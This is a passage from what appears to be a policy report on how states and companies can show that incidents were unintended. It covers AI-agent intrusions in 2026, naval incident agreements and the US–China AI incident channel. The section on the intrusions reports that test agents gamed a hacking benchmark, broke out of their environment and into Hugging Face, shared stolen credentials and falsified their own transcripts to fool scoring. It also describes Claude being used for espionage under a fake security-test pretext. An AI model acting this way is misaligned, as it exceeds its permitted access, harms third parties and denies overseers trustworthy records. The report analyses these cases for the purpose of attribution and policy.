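The same history can support the American explanation. An official who already thought the 1993 accusation was an honest mistake would take it as evidence that American intelligence sometimes gets a ship's cargo badly wrong, and would find a second honest mistake easier to believe, while one who thought it was bullying would more readily believe the Americans were bullying again. The Yinhe case would therefore mostly have confirmed existing opinions.

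Beijing could have used Minab as a more recent example to judge American candour. By the end of March, China had helped bring the strike before the Human Rights Council, while Washington was still declining to admit what some of its own staff had known since the first day. If an American official had then given Beijing a prompt and frank account of a chatbot's mistake and asked to be believed, the official would have had to explain why the Iranians had received no such account of the strike.

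Because China and a third country took part in the inspection at Dammam, nobody could later claim that American sailors had planted or removed anything, as they could have after a boarding. The inspection took weeks and required China's consent, and a government that believed a ship was carrying nuclear components in wartime might fear that the crew would throw them overboard first. It could still follow the ship while someone reread the intelligence report, and in the spring of 2026 rereading the report was enough to expose the error.

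## Intrusions by AI companies' own agents, 2026

People ordered the Minab strike and the planned boarding of the Chinese ship, whatever AI contributed to their information. In 2026, however, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. An agent is an AI model that can run commands and use software by itself, sometimes for days. These agents belonged to private companies, not armed forces, but the companies still had to convince the victims, including a foreign government, that nobody had intended the intrusions.

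### One intrusion, two investigations

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's network. The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, could list the passwords and other credentials the intruder had reached, and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

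Hugging Face did not know who was responsible or which AI model they had used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely available model with no restrictions. Both suggestions implied a human attacker. Hugging Face did not mention the possibility that a developer had lost control of its own models during a test, which is what had happened.

The developer was OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and it didn't know that its agents were responsible either. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert warned it of strange activity on its own research network. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced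 two of those credentials because an intruder had taken them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

The server name alone would have been weak evidence, because a criminal could have hacked OpenAI's server and attacked from there. The matching credentials were conclusive because each company had found them independently. But Hugging Face learned of the match only because OpenAI called, and a government that found a rival's server name in its records could not count on the rival to do the same.

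Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said on the day of the admission that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. No outside investigator had yet examined OpenAI's records. Delangue was probably relying on what he knew of OpenAI, which had come forward and had no obvious reason to steal from a company it did business with. Hugging Face's own records were less useful for judging intent. Fortune (2026) quotes one of its investigators, Adrien Carreira, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That counts against sabotage but does not rule out espionage, since spies also avoid causing damage.

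### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in a test, but they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software server. OpenAI shut the server down, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began within days. The report says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages.

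The breach was still an accident, because nobody at OpenAI intended it. But some staff had known that agents were getting out of their test environment, and the tests had continued. A hostile government that had obtained only the advice of 27 June could have presented it as proof that OpenAI had released the agents deliberately. The American analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school could mislead in the same way.

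### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000.

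The researchers could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' earlier behaviour in training and their later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the report. METR also admits that it considered, when deciding what to write, whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

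To check whether the transcripts were complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check is a good way to detect withheld transcripts if the company has still handed over those agents' messages. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and the check wouldn't detect agents that had been removed from both.

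The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack had used the same model. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out. A rival government would hardly accept an inquiry that relied on the accused company's software, especially a model used in the attack.

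### Why the agents attacked

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string of characters as proof. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used that way. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that those 198 make up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

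Within hours of setting up the board, the agents found a way to calculate the secret strings without breaking into anything. Their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring software to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its string improperly. They therefore looked for information about the scoring software, and thought Hugging Face might hold records of other attempts at the test. METR concludes that the search for this information, more than stealing answers, seems to have been the main motive. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to evade.

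In its later reconstruction, Hugging Face instead inferred that the agent was trying to steal the test solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions. METR's explanation is more convincing because it is based on the agents' reasoning and because the agents could already calculate the strings. But once Hugging Face knew there had been a test, it was right that the agents were trying to cheat on it.

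Nothing in the three accounts suggests that a person ordered the attack, yet it had most of what investigators usually take as signs of human planning. About 700 agents took part, dividing the work and sharing stolen credentials. Many wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway. Stuxnet's code proved human intent because a person had to write its instructions for finding one particular plant. An agent can choose its own target, so even a carefully planned intrusion may have no human planner.

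### Transcripts that the agents falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain entries that agents deliberately falsified. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print the word "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The agents had tampered with the system that ran their commands, so the output was false before it reached the transcript, and a tamper-evident log would not have detected the falsification.

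OpenAI and METR disagree about how much this matters. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring and monitoring systems use. METR says that the agents did alter the transcripts it received, and gives examples. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's systems use a different record, or if OpenAI did not count small experiments. The falsifications METR found were all small and easy to spot, and the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts, but more skilful falsifications might have gone unnoticed.

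The agents' reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the scoring software, not human investigators. That would do little to reassure a foreign government, because if an agent falsifies its records to pass a test, its owner may unknowingly hand over false evidence. If the government discovers the falsification, it will probably suspect the owner first.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI model broke into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The news became public later that month, on the second day of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington (The Straits Times, *US v China*, 2026).

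Australia is an American ally and shares intelligence with the United States, so it had little reason to suspect Washington of using OpenAI to raid its health records. A calm response from Canberra is therefore poor evidence that a rival would accept the same explanation. Suppose that a delay of 12 weeks is three times as likely after a deliberate intrusion as after an accident. An ally that began by thinking there was a one in 1,000 chance of a deliberate intrusion would raise its estimate to about three in 1,000, and could still treat the delay as bad management. A rival that began at 30% would raise its estimate to 56%. (These figures are invented.)

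The notice is evidence of an accident if the Australian government had not already found the intrusion, because a spy agency that had broken in unnoticed would have no reason to report itself. It is weaker evidence if OpenAI expected the intrusion to become public anyway, which was more likely after the Hugging Face breach prompted so much scrutiny. A rival would also ask why OpenAI waited at least ten days after learning of the intrusion to report it, and whether American officials used that time to look at the data.

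If the portal had been Chinese, OpenAI would have had to convince the Chinese government that nobody in the company had intended the break-in, and the US government would have had to show that no American agency had asked for it. The US government might be no more trusting if a Chinese company's agent broke into an American portal.

Beijing might have been reassured that OpenAI's agents had also attacked the company's own network and probed US government websites, which an American intelligence operation would be unlikely to do. Anthropic and Google disclosed breaches of their own in 2026. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Each disclosure makes it more plausible that a later intrusion is an accident, but a government that wants to spy with AI agents could use that as an excuse.

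### GTG-1002 and the invented security test

A deliberate intrusion can look much like an accidental one to its victims. In November 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, attributed an espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. According to Anthropic, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did most of the work in between. The group told Claude that its members worked for a security firm and were testing the organisations' defences.

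Like Hugging Face, an organisation with only its own records would have seen a very fast automated intruder looking for credentials. The choice of targets might have helped it judge the intent, since spies usually want particular secrets. However, Hugging Face held valuable private data, and a victim that knew of no other intrusions couldn't have seen a pattern in the targets.

The scale of an attack is also becoming a less reliable sign that a state is behind it, because one person using AI can now carry out an intrusion of a size that previously needed a team. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes how one operator, whom investigators have not linked to any state, used two AI systems against nine Mexican government targets in about seven weeks.

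The best evidence of intent was in the instructions given to the AI, which the AI companies held. OpenAI's agents had instructions to solve a test problem in one permitted way. Anthropic, by contrast, could see people directing Claude towards their targets, so its claim that the campaign was deliberate was fairly strong. Its attribution of the campaign to the Chinese state is harder to assess, because it did not publish the technical traces outsiders would need to check it.

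Both sets of instructions described the work as a security test, but only OpenAI's test was real. Investigators therefore can't treat a transcript's mention of a test as proof that there was one. A real test could also be a pretext. A government could give its agents impossible tasks, switch off their safeguards and let them discover that the answers might be on a rival's server. If the agents broke in, every transcript would be genuine and none would contain an order to attack. Investigators would have to find out who designed the test and why.

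Investigators might also have to examine how the model was trained. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the main model for probing its surroundings and cheating, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on. A government could deliberately reward the same behaviour. METR's investigation at OpenAI did not cover training, and The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full inquiry, including into the causes of the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

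### Reassurance between Washington and Beijing

Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing has a clear way to reassure the other. The Hugging Face case mostly supports his argument. The two companies were in the same country and already did business together, and one volunteered what it knew, but the independent report did not come out until 44 days after the attack ended.

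Rivals could copy part of what the companies did. If an American firm told China which credentials its agents had stolen, Chinese investigators could check the list against their own records within hours. A match would be good evidence of who had broken in, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had ordered the theft, because the list would be the same either way.

The Chinese investigators would need the transcripts, the test instructions and probably the training records to judge intent. OpenAI let METR publish only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning and removed some details of how the main model was trained, in both cases to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI would probably show a Chinese team much less, and a Chinese company would have the same reasons to refuse an American team. The incident channel the two governments agreed to set up in September could speed up the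 first call, but it has no means of verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

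## Incident agreements from 1971 to the proposals for autonomous weapons

Rival states had been making agreements about dangerous incidents for 55 years when the United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents in 2026. None of the main agreements gave either side a way to prove that an incident was unintended. The most successful one worked anyway because it dealt with what ships and aircraft did rather than what their commanders intended.

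### The accidents agreement of 1971

During the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, American and Soviet negotiators found that both sides worried about starting a nuclear war by accident. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* lists the possible triggers as a technical malfunction, a human failure, a misinterpreted incident or an unauthorised act. The two governments signed the agreement on 30 September 1971.

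Article 2 obliges each side to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon must also try at once to make it harmless or destroy it.

The word "unexplained" means that the duty begins before anyone knows the cause. A government that has lost control of a missile can report that something has happened and that it does not know why. If the article covered only accidents and unauthorised acts, the government would first have to work out whether the incident was either of these, and its lawyers might advise it to keep quiet until then. After the Belgrade bombing and the BrahMos launch, the United States and India would not have had to correct themselves if their first messages had offered no cause.

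Article 3 also requires each government to tell the other if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems, when this could create a risk of nuclear war. It does not have to say who it thinks is interfering, which is sensible when the culprit might be a third party. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, Article 5 requires each side to make its actions less likely to be misinterpreted, and lets it ask the other for information. Urgent messages go over the hotline.

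The agreement does not require evidence, so a call proves little by itself. The duty to call mainly makes silence stronger evidence of an attack. Suppose that, without an agreement, an innocent government would call within the hour 30% of the time and a guilty one 20% of the time. With an agreement, the innocent government calls 95% of the time, and the guilty one calls 60% of the time because it knows silence would look bad. If the rival initially thinks an attack is 10% likely, a call lowers its estimate to about 7% in both cases. Silence raises the estimate to only 11% without the agreement, but to 47% with it.

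These figures are invented, and the result depends on innocent governments making the call. If they often fail to, because their officers are confused or their leaders can't agree on what to say, a rival that treats silence as a sign of guilt will make a dangerous mistake. The 1971 agreement also covers only nuclear incidents, so it would not apply if an armed drone rammed a patrol boat.

### Rules about conduct at sea

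In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and their aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) attributes the Soviet acceptance to an encounter that year in which a Soviet destroyer fared worse than the British carrier Ark Royal. The leaders of the American and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

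Its rules concern things that the other side can see:

- Ships must keep well clear of each other, stay out of the other side's formations, and signal when they manoeuvre nearby.
- Surveillance ships must keep a safe distance from the ships they are watching.
- Crews must not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, shine lights on their bridges or launch objects towards them.
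- Pilots must approach with great caution, and must not practise attacks on the other side's ships or perform aerobatics over them.

Each side also gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

One side can show that a captain broke one of these rules without establishing his intentions. A photograph of a gun trained on an American destroyer is enough, whether the Soviet captain had orders from Moscow, was showing off, or had a faulty turret. In each case the Americans would ask that it not happen again, and the Soviet navy could agree to that without admitting to anything.

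Complaints went first through the naval attachés in the two capitals and then to an annual review. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how this worked in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States sent the USS Harlan County to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and claimed that Soviet ships and aircraft broke the rules six times between 11 and 18 April. US Navy officials protested to the Soviet attaché. After two more incidents that month, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review was the agreement's means of redress for violations, and that the Soviets might call a postponement a breach. The American delegation went to Moscow but declined the more lavish social events,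 and the Soviet officers repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

John Lehman, Secretary of the Navy under President Reagan, said in 1983 that when a kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The US Navy in turn changed how its pilots joined up with Soviet bombers. When a practice stopped after a complaint, the Americans learned that Soviet commanders could stop it. They did not learn whether the commanders had ordered it, but they did not need to know that to prevent the next collision.

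A yearly review also has more evidence to consider than a cabinet meeting the morning after an incident. One close pass may be a pilot's misjudgement, while a dozen similar passes in a season probably reflect a policy. This helps only with incidents that both governments can leave until the next meeting, which would exclude a collision that drowned three sailors.

### How much the 1972 agreement achieved

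According to a review published by Air University, Winkler's book on the subject demonstrates a dramatic fall in the number and severity of incidents after 1972. Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He was judging his own navy's work, but he also favoured a more aggressive strategy against the Soviet fleet and had little reason to exaggerate the benefits of an agreement made during détente. Horowitz, however, writes that the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly".

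Both assessments could be right. Accidents at sea had not started a war before 1972 either, so the agreement could have prevented most of the bumping and mock attacks while lowering an already small risk of war by only a little. The agreement's effect is also hard to separate from that of the general improvement in relations at the time. The best evidence that the agreement had its own effect is that the reviews continued and, in Winkler's account, remained cordial in the early 1980s, when relations were much worse.

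The agreement applied only on the high seas. In early 1988 the United States asserted a right of passage by sending two warships through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed, and Soviet ships rammed both of them. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) treats this as a violation of the agreement. The Air University review suggests that the rules were unclear there because the waters were disputed, which seems more accurate. The Soviet intent was unusually clear, because the Soviets had warned by radio that they had orders to strike. Neither side fired, so an openly deliberate collision did less damage to peace than many people fear an ambiguous one would.

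The reviews continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. In April 2016, Russian attack aircraft flew very low over the USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, and a Russian fighter performed a roll over an American reconnaissance plane. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, called these "rare hiccups" in the agreement's 44 years. According to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019), American and Russian delegations were still meeting in July 2019 to review the past year's encounters.

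Europe has a faster procedure on land. Under the Vienna Document, an agreement on military transparency, a state worried by another's unusual military activity can request an explanation and should receive a reply within 48 hours (Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*), though the reply may be false.

### The US–China agreements

In January 1998 the United States and China agreed to consult regularly on military safety at sea. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the American delegation did not want "incidents at sea" in the title because of the phrase's Cold War associations. The text still borrowed many provisions from the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement, but it left out the special signals ships used to tell each other what they were about to do. The new agreement set up annual meetings whose details would stay private so that officers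 could speak freely.

Three years later, on 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided about 110 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese air base without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. China said the American plane had suddenly turned into the fighter. The American pilot said he had been flying straight and level on autopilot when the fighter hit him on its third close approach. The two sides disputed who was to blame, but nobody seriously argued that either pilot had meant to crash.

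Under the 1998 agreement, the two militaries held a special meeting in Guam that September to discuss the collision. The agreement did not help in the first hours, when Chinese officials did not answer American calls. Diplomats ended the standoff with a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the plane's landing without verbal clearance. The United States did not accept responsibility for the collision, but China could present the letter at home as an apology. China later asked for about $1 million in costs and refused the American offer of $34,567.

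A rule about distance could in principle have made it less important which plane turned. A pilot who flies within a few metres of a large, slow aircraft is reckless even if the other plane then moves. But China objected to the surveillance flight itself, so it would hardly have accepted a discussion limited to flying technique. The American and Soviet navies had both wanted to operate freely on the high seas, and they took each other's presence for granted in their agreement. China and the United States still disagree about what foreign warships and military aircraft may do near China's coast.

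In 2014 the US and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum with rules for encounters at sea, and in 2015 they added rules for encounters in the air. One of their memorandums provides for a yearly assessment of incidents. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* calls the existing understandings ambiguous and voluntary, and suggests using the assessment to discuss disputed legal terms such as "due regard". Also in 2014, navies around the western Pacific adopted a Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, with standard English phrases and coloured flares. gCaptain's *Pacific Accord on Maritime Code Could Help Prevent Conflicts* quotes a draft describing the code as "not legally binding". A Chinese vice admiral, Xu Hongmeng, said it would not affect conduct in the disputed waters of the East and South China Seas, where dangerous encounters are most likely.

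Dangerous encounters continued after both agreements. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS Decatur, and in June 2023 the United States complained of another unsafe pass in the Taiwan Strait. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, thinks that Chinese officials raise the perceived risk in order to discourage American operations near China. If he is right, better safety rules would reduce China's leverage. The Soviet Union had less to lose from such rules in 1972, because its growing navy also wanted to sail safely near American ships.

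### The balloon and the call that China declined

The clearest failure of military communication came in 2023, after a large Chinese balloon drifted over Alaska, Canada and the United States in late January. On 3 February China expressed regret and said that the balloon was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, which the wind had blown off course. The next day an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. China's defence ministry later said that the American use of force had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

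China's claim of an accident may have been partly true. American officials concluded that the balloon carried surveillance equipment, which made the story about weather research hard to believe. But officials told The Washington Post that they had tracked it from its launch on Hainan towards Guam, and that unexpected winds might have carried it north. If so, China intended to spy with the balloon but not to fly it across the American mainland. By lying about its purpose, China would have made the true part of its explanation less credible.

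China's military had already been avoiding calls with the American military, so its refusal is weak evidence of guilt, even though it is odd for a government that claims an accident to refuse a chance to explain it. According to CNAS, China seems to treat military links as a reward for less hostile American behaviour, while the United States values them most when relations are bad. Diplomats were still talking, and China had expressed its regret through them. The two countries' military leaders spoke in December 2023, for the first time in over a year.

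### An agreement for autonomous systems

In a 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre proposed that states extend the approach of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to autonomous systems. Their "international autonomous incidents agreement" would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave when they meet other countries' forces. Under the agreement, governments could also share information about deployments in disputed areas, consult through their militaries, and keep a hotline for incidents. Outsiders cannot see a drone's program, but they could check whether it follows the rules by observing how close it comes and whether it gives way.

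The paper also draws on prize law, the old rules on how warships and privateers could stop and seize merchant ships in wartime. The captains who applied it spent long periods beyond the reach of orders, as an autonomous vessel does without a radio link. Prize law broke down in the First World War because submarines could follow it only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and they soon stopped complying. An autonomous vessel required to broadcast its position in wartime would face the same choice between following the rule and avoiding attack.

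Even without an agreement, a state could announce how its machines will behave. One suggestion is that an autonomous ship fires only if someone fires at it first. Horowitz and Scharre argue that the result could be stable if every state adopted this rule. But the rule depends on the ship correctly detecting an attack, and a spoofed signal or a misread radar echo could cause a false detection. Two ships could then fight a small battle even though both followed the rule.

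The same paper proposes marking systems with paint, lights, flags or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. After a collision, the victim could use the mark to judge whether a human operator had probably been steering. Horowitz and Scharre caution that states would need good reasons to mark their systems truthfully, and that "levels of autonomy" are hard to define when one vessel can switch between modes. A dishonest state could also steer a drone into a foreign boat by remote control while displaying lights that marked it as autonomous, then cite the lights as evidence that the collision was an accident.

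They also suggest keeping autonomous systems out of some areas, such as demilitarised zones or airspace near airline routes. Outsiders could check compliance fairly easily. The rule would be most useful in disputed waters, but governments may refuse to apply it there because staying away could look like giving up a claim.

*Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (Kahn, 2023) gives more attention to the aftermath of incidents. It proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement that would combine basic guidelines for using AI-enabled systems with a protocol for accidents, which would guide the governments involved and give them ways to avoid a conflict neither wants. The agreement would also establish who is responsible and accountable when no human made the decision on the spot. This could help in the imagined collision in the strait, where the owner's best defence is that nobody ordered the ramming.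 If owners had accepted responsibility in advance for whatever their machines do, the victim could demand compensation and a halt to patrols without showing intent. The victim would still need to judge intent before deciding whether to expect another attack.

### The CNAS rules for uncrewed systems

The 2024 CNAS study turns these ideas into specific measures for the United States and China, covering autonomous and remotely controlled craft. It recommends focusing on what the other side can verify.

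| A rival could often check | A rival could not readily check |
|---|---|
| A drone's position, speed and height | Whether it is autonomous or under remote control |
| Its lights and markings | When its program allows it to use force |
| Whether some types carry weapons | Which state or company is operating it |
| What it broadcasts to others | How many more are in the area |

The first item in the right-hand column undermines the proposal to mark autonomy, because a rival can see the mark but can't tell whether it is true. These rules would also do little to help a government judge intent, since nearly everything it would need to know is in that same column.

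The study's proposals are meant to close gaps in existing agreements. Shugart notes that the 2014 memorandum appears to exclude uncrewed warships because of how it defines its terms. It includes guidance for commanders against shining lasers at people, but none on blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. It also says neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent. In December 2016 the Chinese navy picked up an American underwater glider off the Philippines and returned it five days later, saying it had removed an unidentified object to protect shipping. A clear rule against taking uncrewed craft would have made that explanation harder to offer.

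CNAS suggests three steps. The United States and its partners would first declare that they will apply the existing rules to their uncrewed craft. The United States would then negotiate small amendments with China, and later a fuller agreement. The two sides would provide radio frequencies for contacting drones, avoid blinding each other's navigation sensors, and keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft. They could also announce areas where their uncrewed craft would carry no weapons.

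The most useful proposal for judging an accident claim is a signal that a craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under control. A warning before any harm lets the other side move away or prepare to disable the craft. An attacker who sent one would give up surprise, so the warning would be better evidence of an accident than an apology afterwards. The evidence would be stronger still if the rules let the threatened side destroy any craft that its owner had declared out of control. But the owner has to notice the problem in time. A navy can't easily tell that a drone out of radio contact is misbehaving, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

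Verification will be difficult to negotiate. According to the CNAS study, Chinese experts tend to think that it favours the stronger side, and some believe the United States misused it against the Soviet Union. China also regards trust as a condition for verification, whereas Western governments usually hope that verification will create trust. The general idea has drawn some Chinese interest. Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the People's Liberation Army cited the 1972 agreement in a 2020 article calling for measures that would cover military AI.

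### A collision over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, dumped fuel on it and flew in front of it. According to the United States, one fighter then struck the drone's propeller, and the operators brought the drone down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had crashed after a sharp manoeuvre. The Pentagon released video from the drone. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said the aggressive flying was intentional but he was not sure whether the collision was.

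Shugart writes that the fighters' behaviour would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had had a crew. The 1972 text defines aircraft as manned, so it did not protect the drone. If the definition had included drones, the United States would not have needed to find out whether the pilot meant to hit the propeller, because dumping fuel on the drone and cutting across its path would have been violations in themselves.

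An updated rule probably would not have prevented the collision, as CNAS itself acknowledges, because nothing stops a state from breaking such a rule when it wants to. Russia had reasons to drive American surveillance away from its war in Ukraine, as China has to drive it away from the Chinese coast. The aftermath went better than in the balloon case five weeks earlier. The American and Russian defence ministers spoke the next day, though they disagreed about what had happened.

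### Testing the rules in an imagined crisis

CNAS tried out its options in a tabletop exercise, in which participants talked through the decisions they would make as an imagined crisis between the United States and China developed. According to Shugart, the results indicated that confidence-building measures may be ineffective once a crisis is fully under way.

Each side may find drones too useful to restrict. A government can show resolve by shooting down a drone, and Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggested that this is less likely to provoke forceful retaliation than shooting down a crewed aircraft. CNAS calls such a shootdown a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. The CNAS proposals allow for it by letting either side exempt its uncrewed systems at any time, except from the nuclear ban.

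An exercise like this can show why leaders might abandon the rules, but not how often they would. If they did, claims that an incident was accidental would become harder to believe when they mattered most. Once both sides are destroying drones to send messages, an accidental collision will look like another message. In peacetime, the same collision would break an established pattern of safe behaviour, so the other side would have more reason to ask what had gone wrong.

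In 2026 Horowitz restated the case for an autonomous incidents agreement in more modest terms. He expects it to work best in peacetime and thinks it could build on the existing US–China talks about maritime incidents. He acknowledges that signaling that an event involving software was an accident is difficult, and that some doubt about a system's autonomy will always remain. Sharing information about deployments might still make governments more willing to warn each other when something goes wrong.

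He also points out that information that reassures a rival may reveal what a system can do, or help the rival make its own AI more reliable and so more effective in war. The easiest measures to agree on, he suggests, would be modern equivalents of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because they improve safety without adding military capability. He says it remains unclear how an equivalent for AI could work technically.

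## The US–China channel for AI incidents, 2026

In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a new channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but the agreement contained no rules of conduct. By late November, neither government had publicly explained what would count as an incident, who would answer a call or what would happen after one.

### From Switzerland to Beijing

The idea of an emergency line for AI dates from about 2023, when Xi Jinping seemed serious about it at a meeting with American leaders in Woodside, California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). American officials had high hopes for the first talks, in Switzerland in 2024, but four attendees told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American export controls.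 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the two governments held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years after the Swiss talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents. The Trump administration became interested in dialogue in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Days before Trump flew to Beijing in May, an American official said the White House wanted a channel but had not decided what form it would take.

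At the Beijing summit, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, which China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose as a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. This is easier to discuss than one government's claim that an incident was an accident, because neither government is the suspect when a criminal gang steals a model. In July Trump confirmed a Reuters report that the talks would go ahead with Bessent leading the American side, according to Asia Times (2026).

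### Two texts of the September agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has three sentences on AI. Under it, the two sides would establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November 2026, and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

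The White House text is almost the same, except that it replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, and adds that the two leaders agreed to use that term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Beijing kept "AI", and its foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports. The difference matters only if the two governments mean different systems. "Superintelligence" normally means AI that surpasses people in every field, and an official who read it that way could decide that the agreement didn't cover a patrol drone's error.

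The Chinese text deals with the two militaries separately. It says they would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but does not connect this with the AI channel. The Treasury was leading the AI talks for the United States, so the governments probably did not intend the AI channel to be military. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

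### The talks in November

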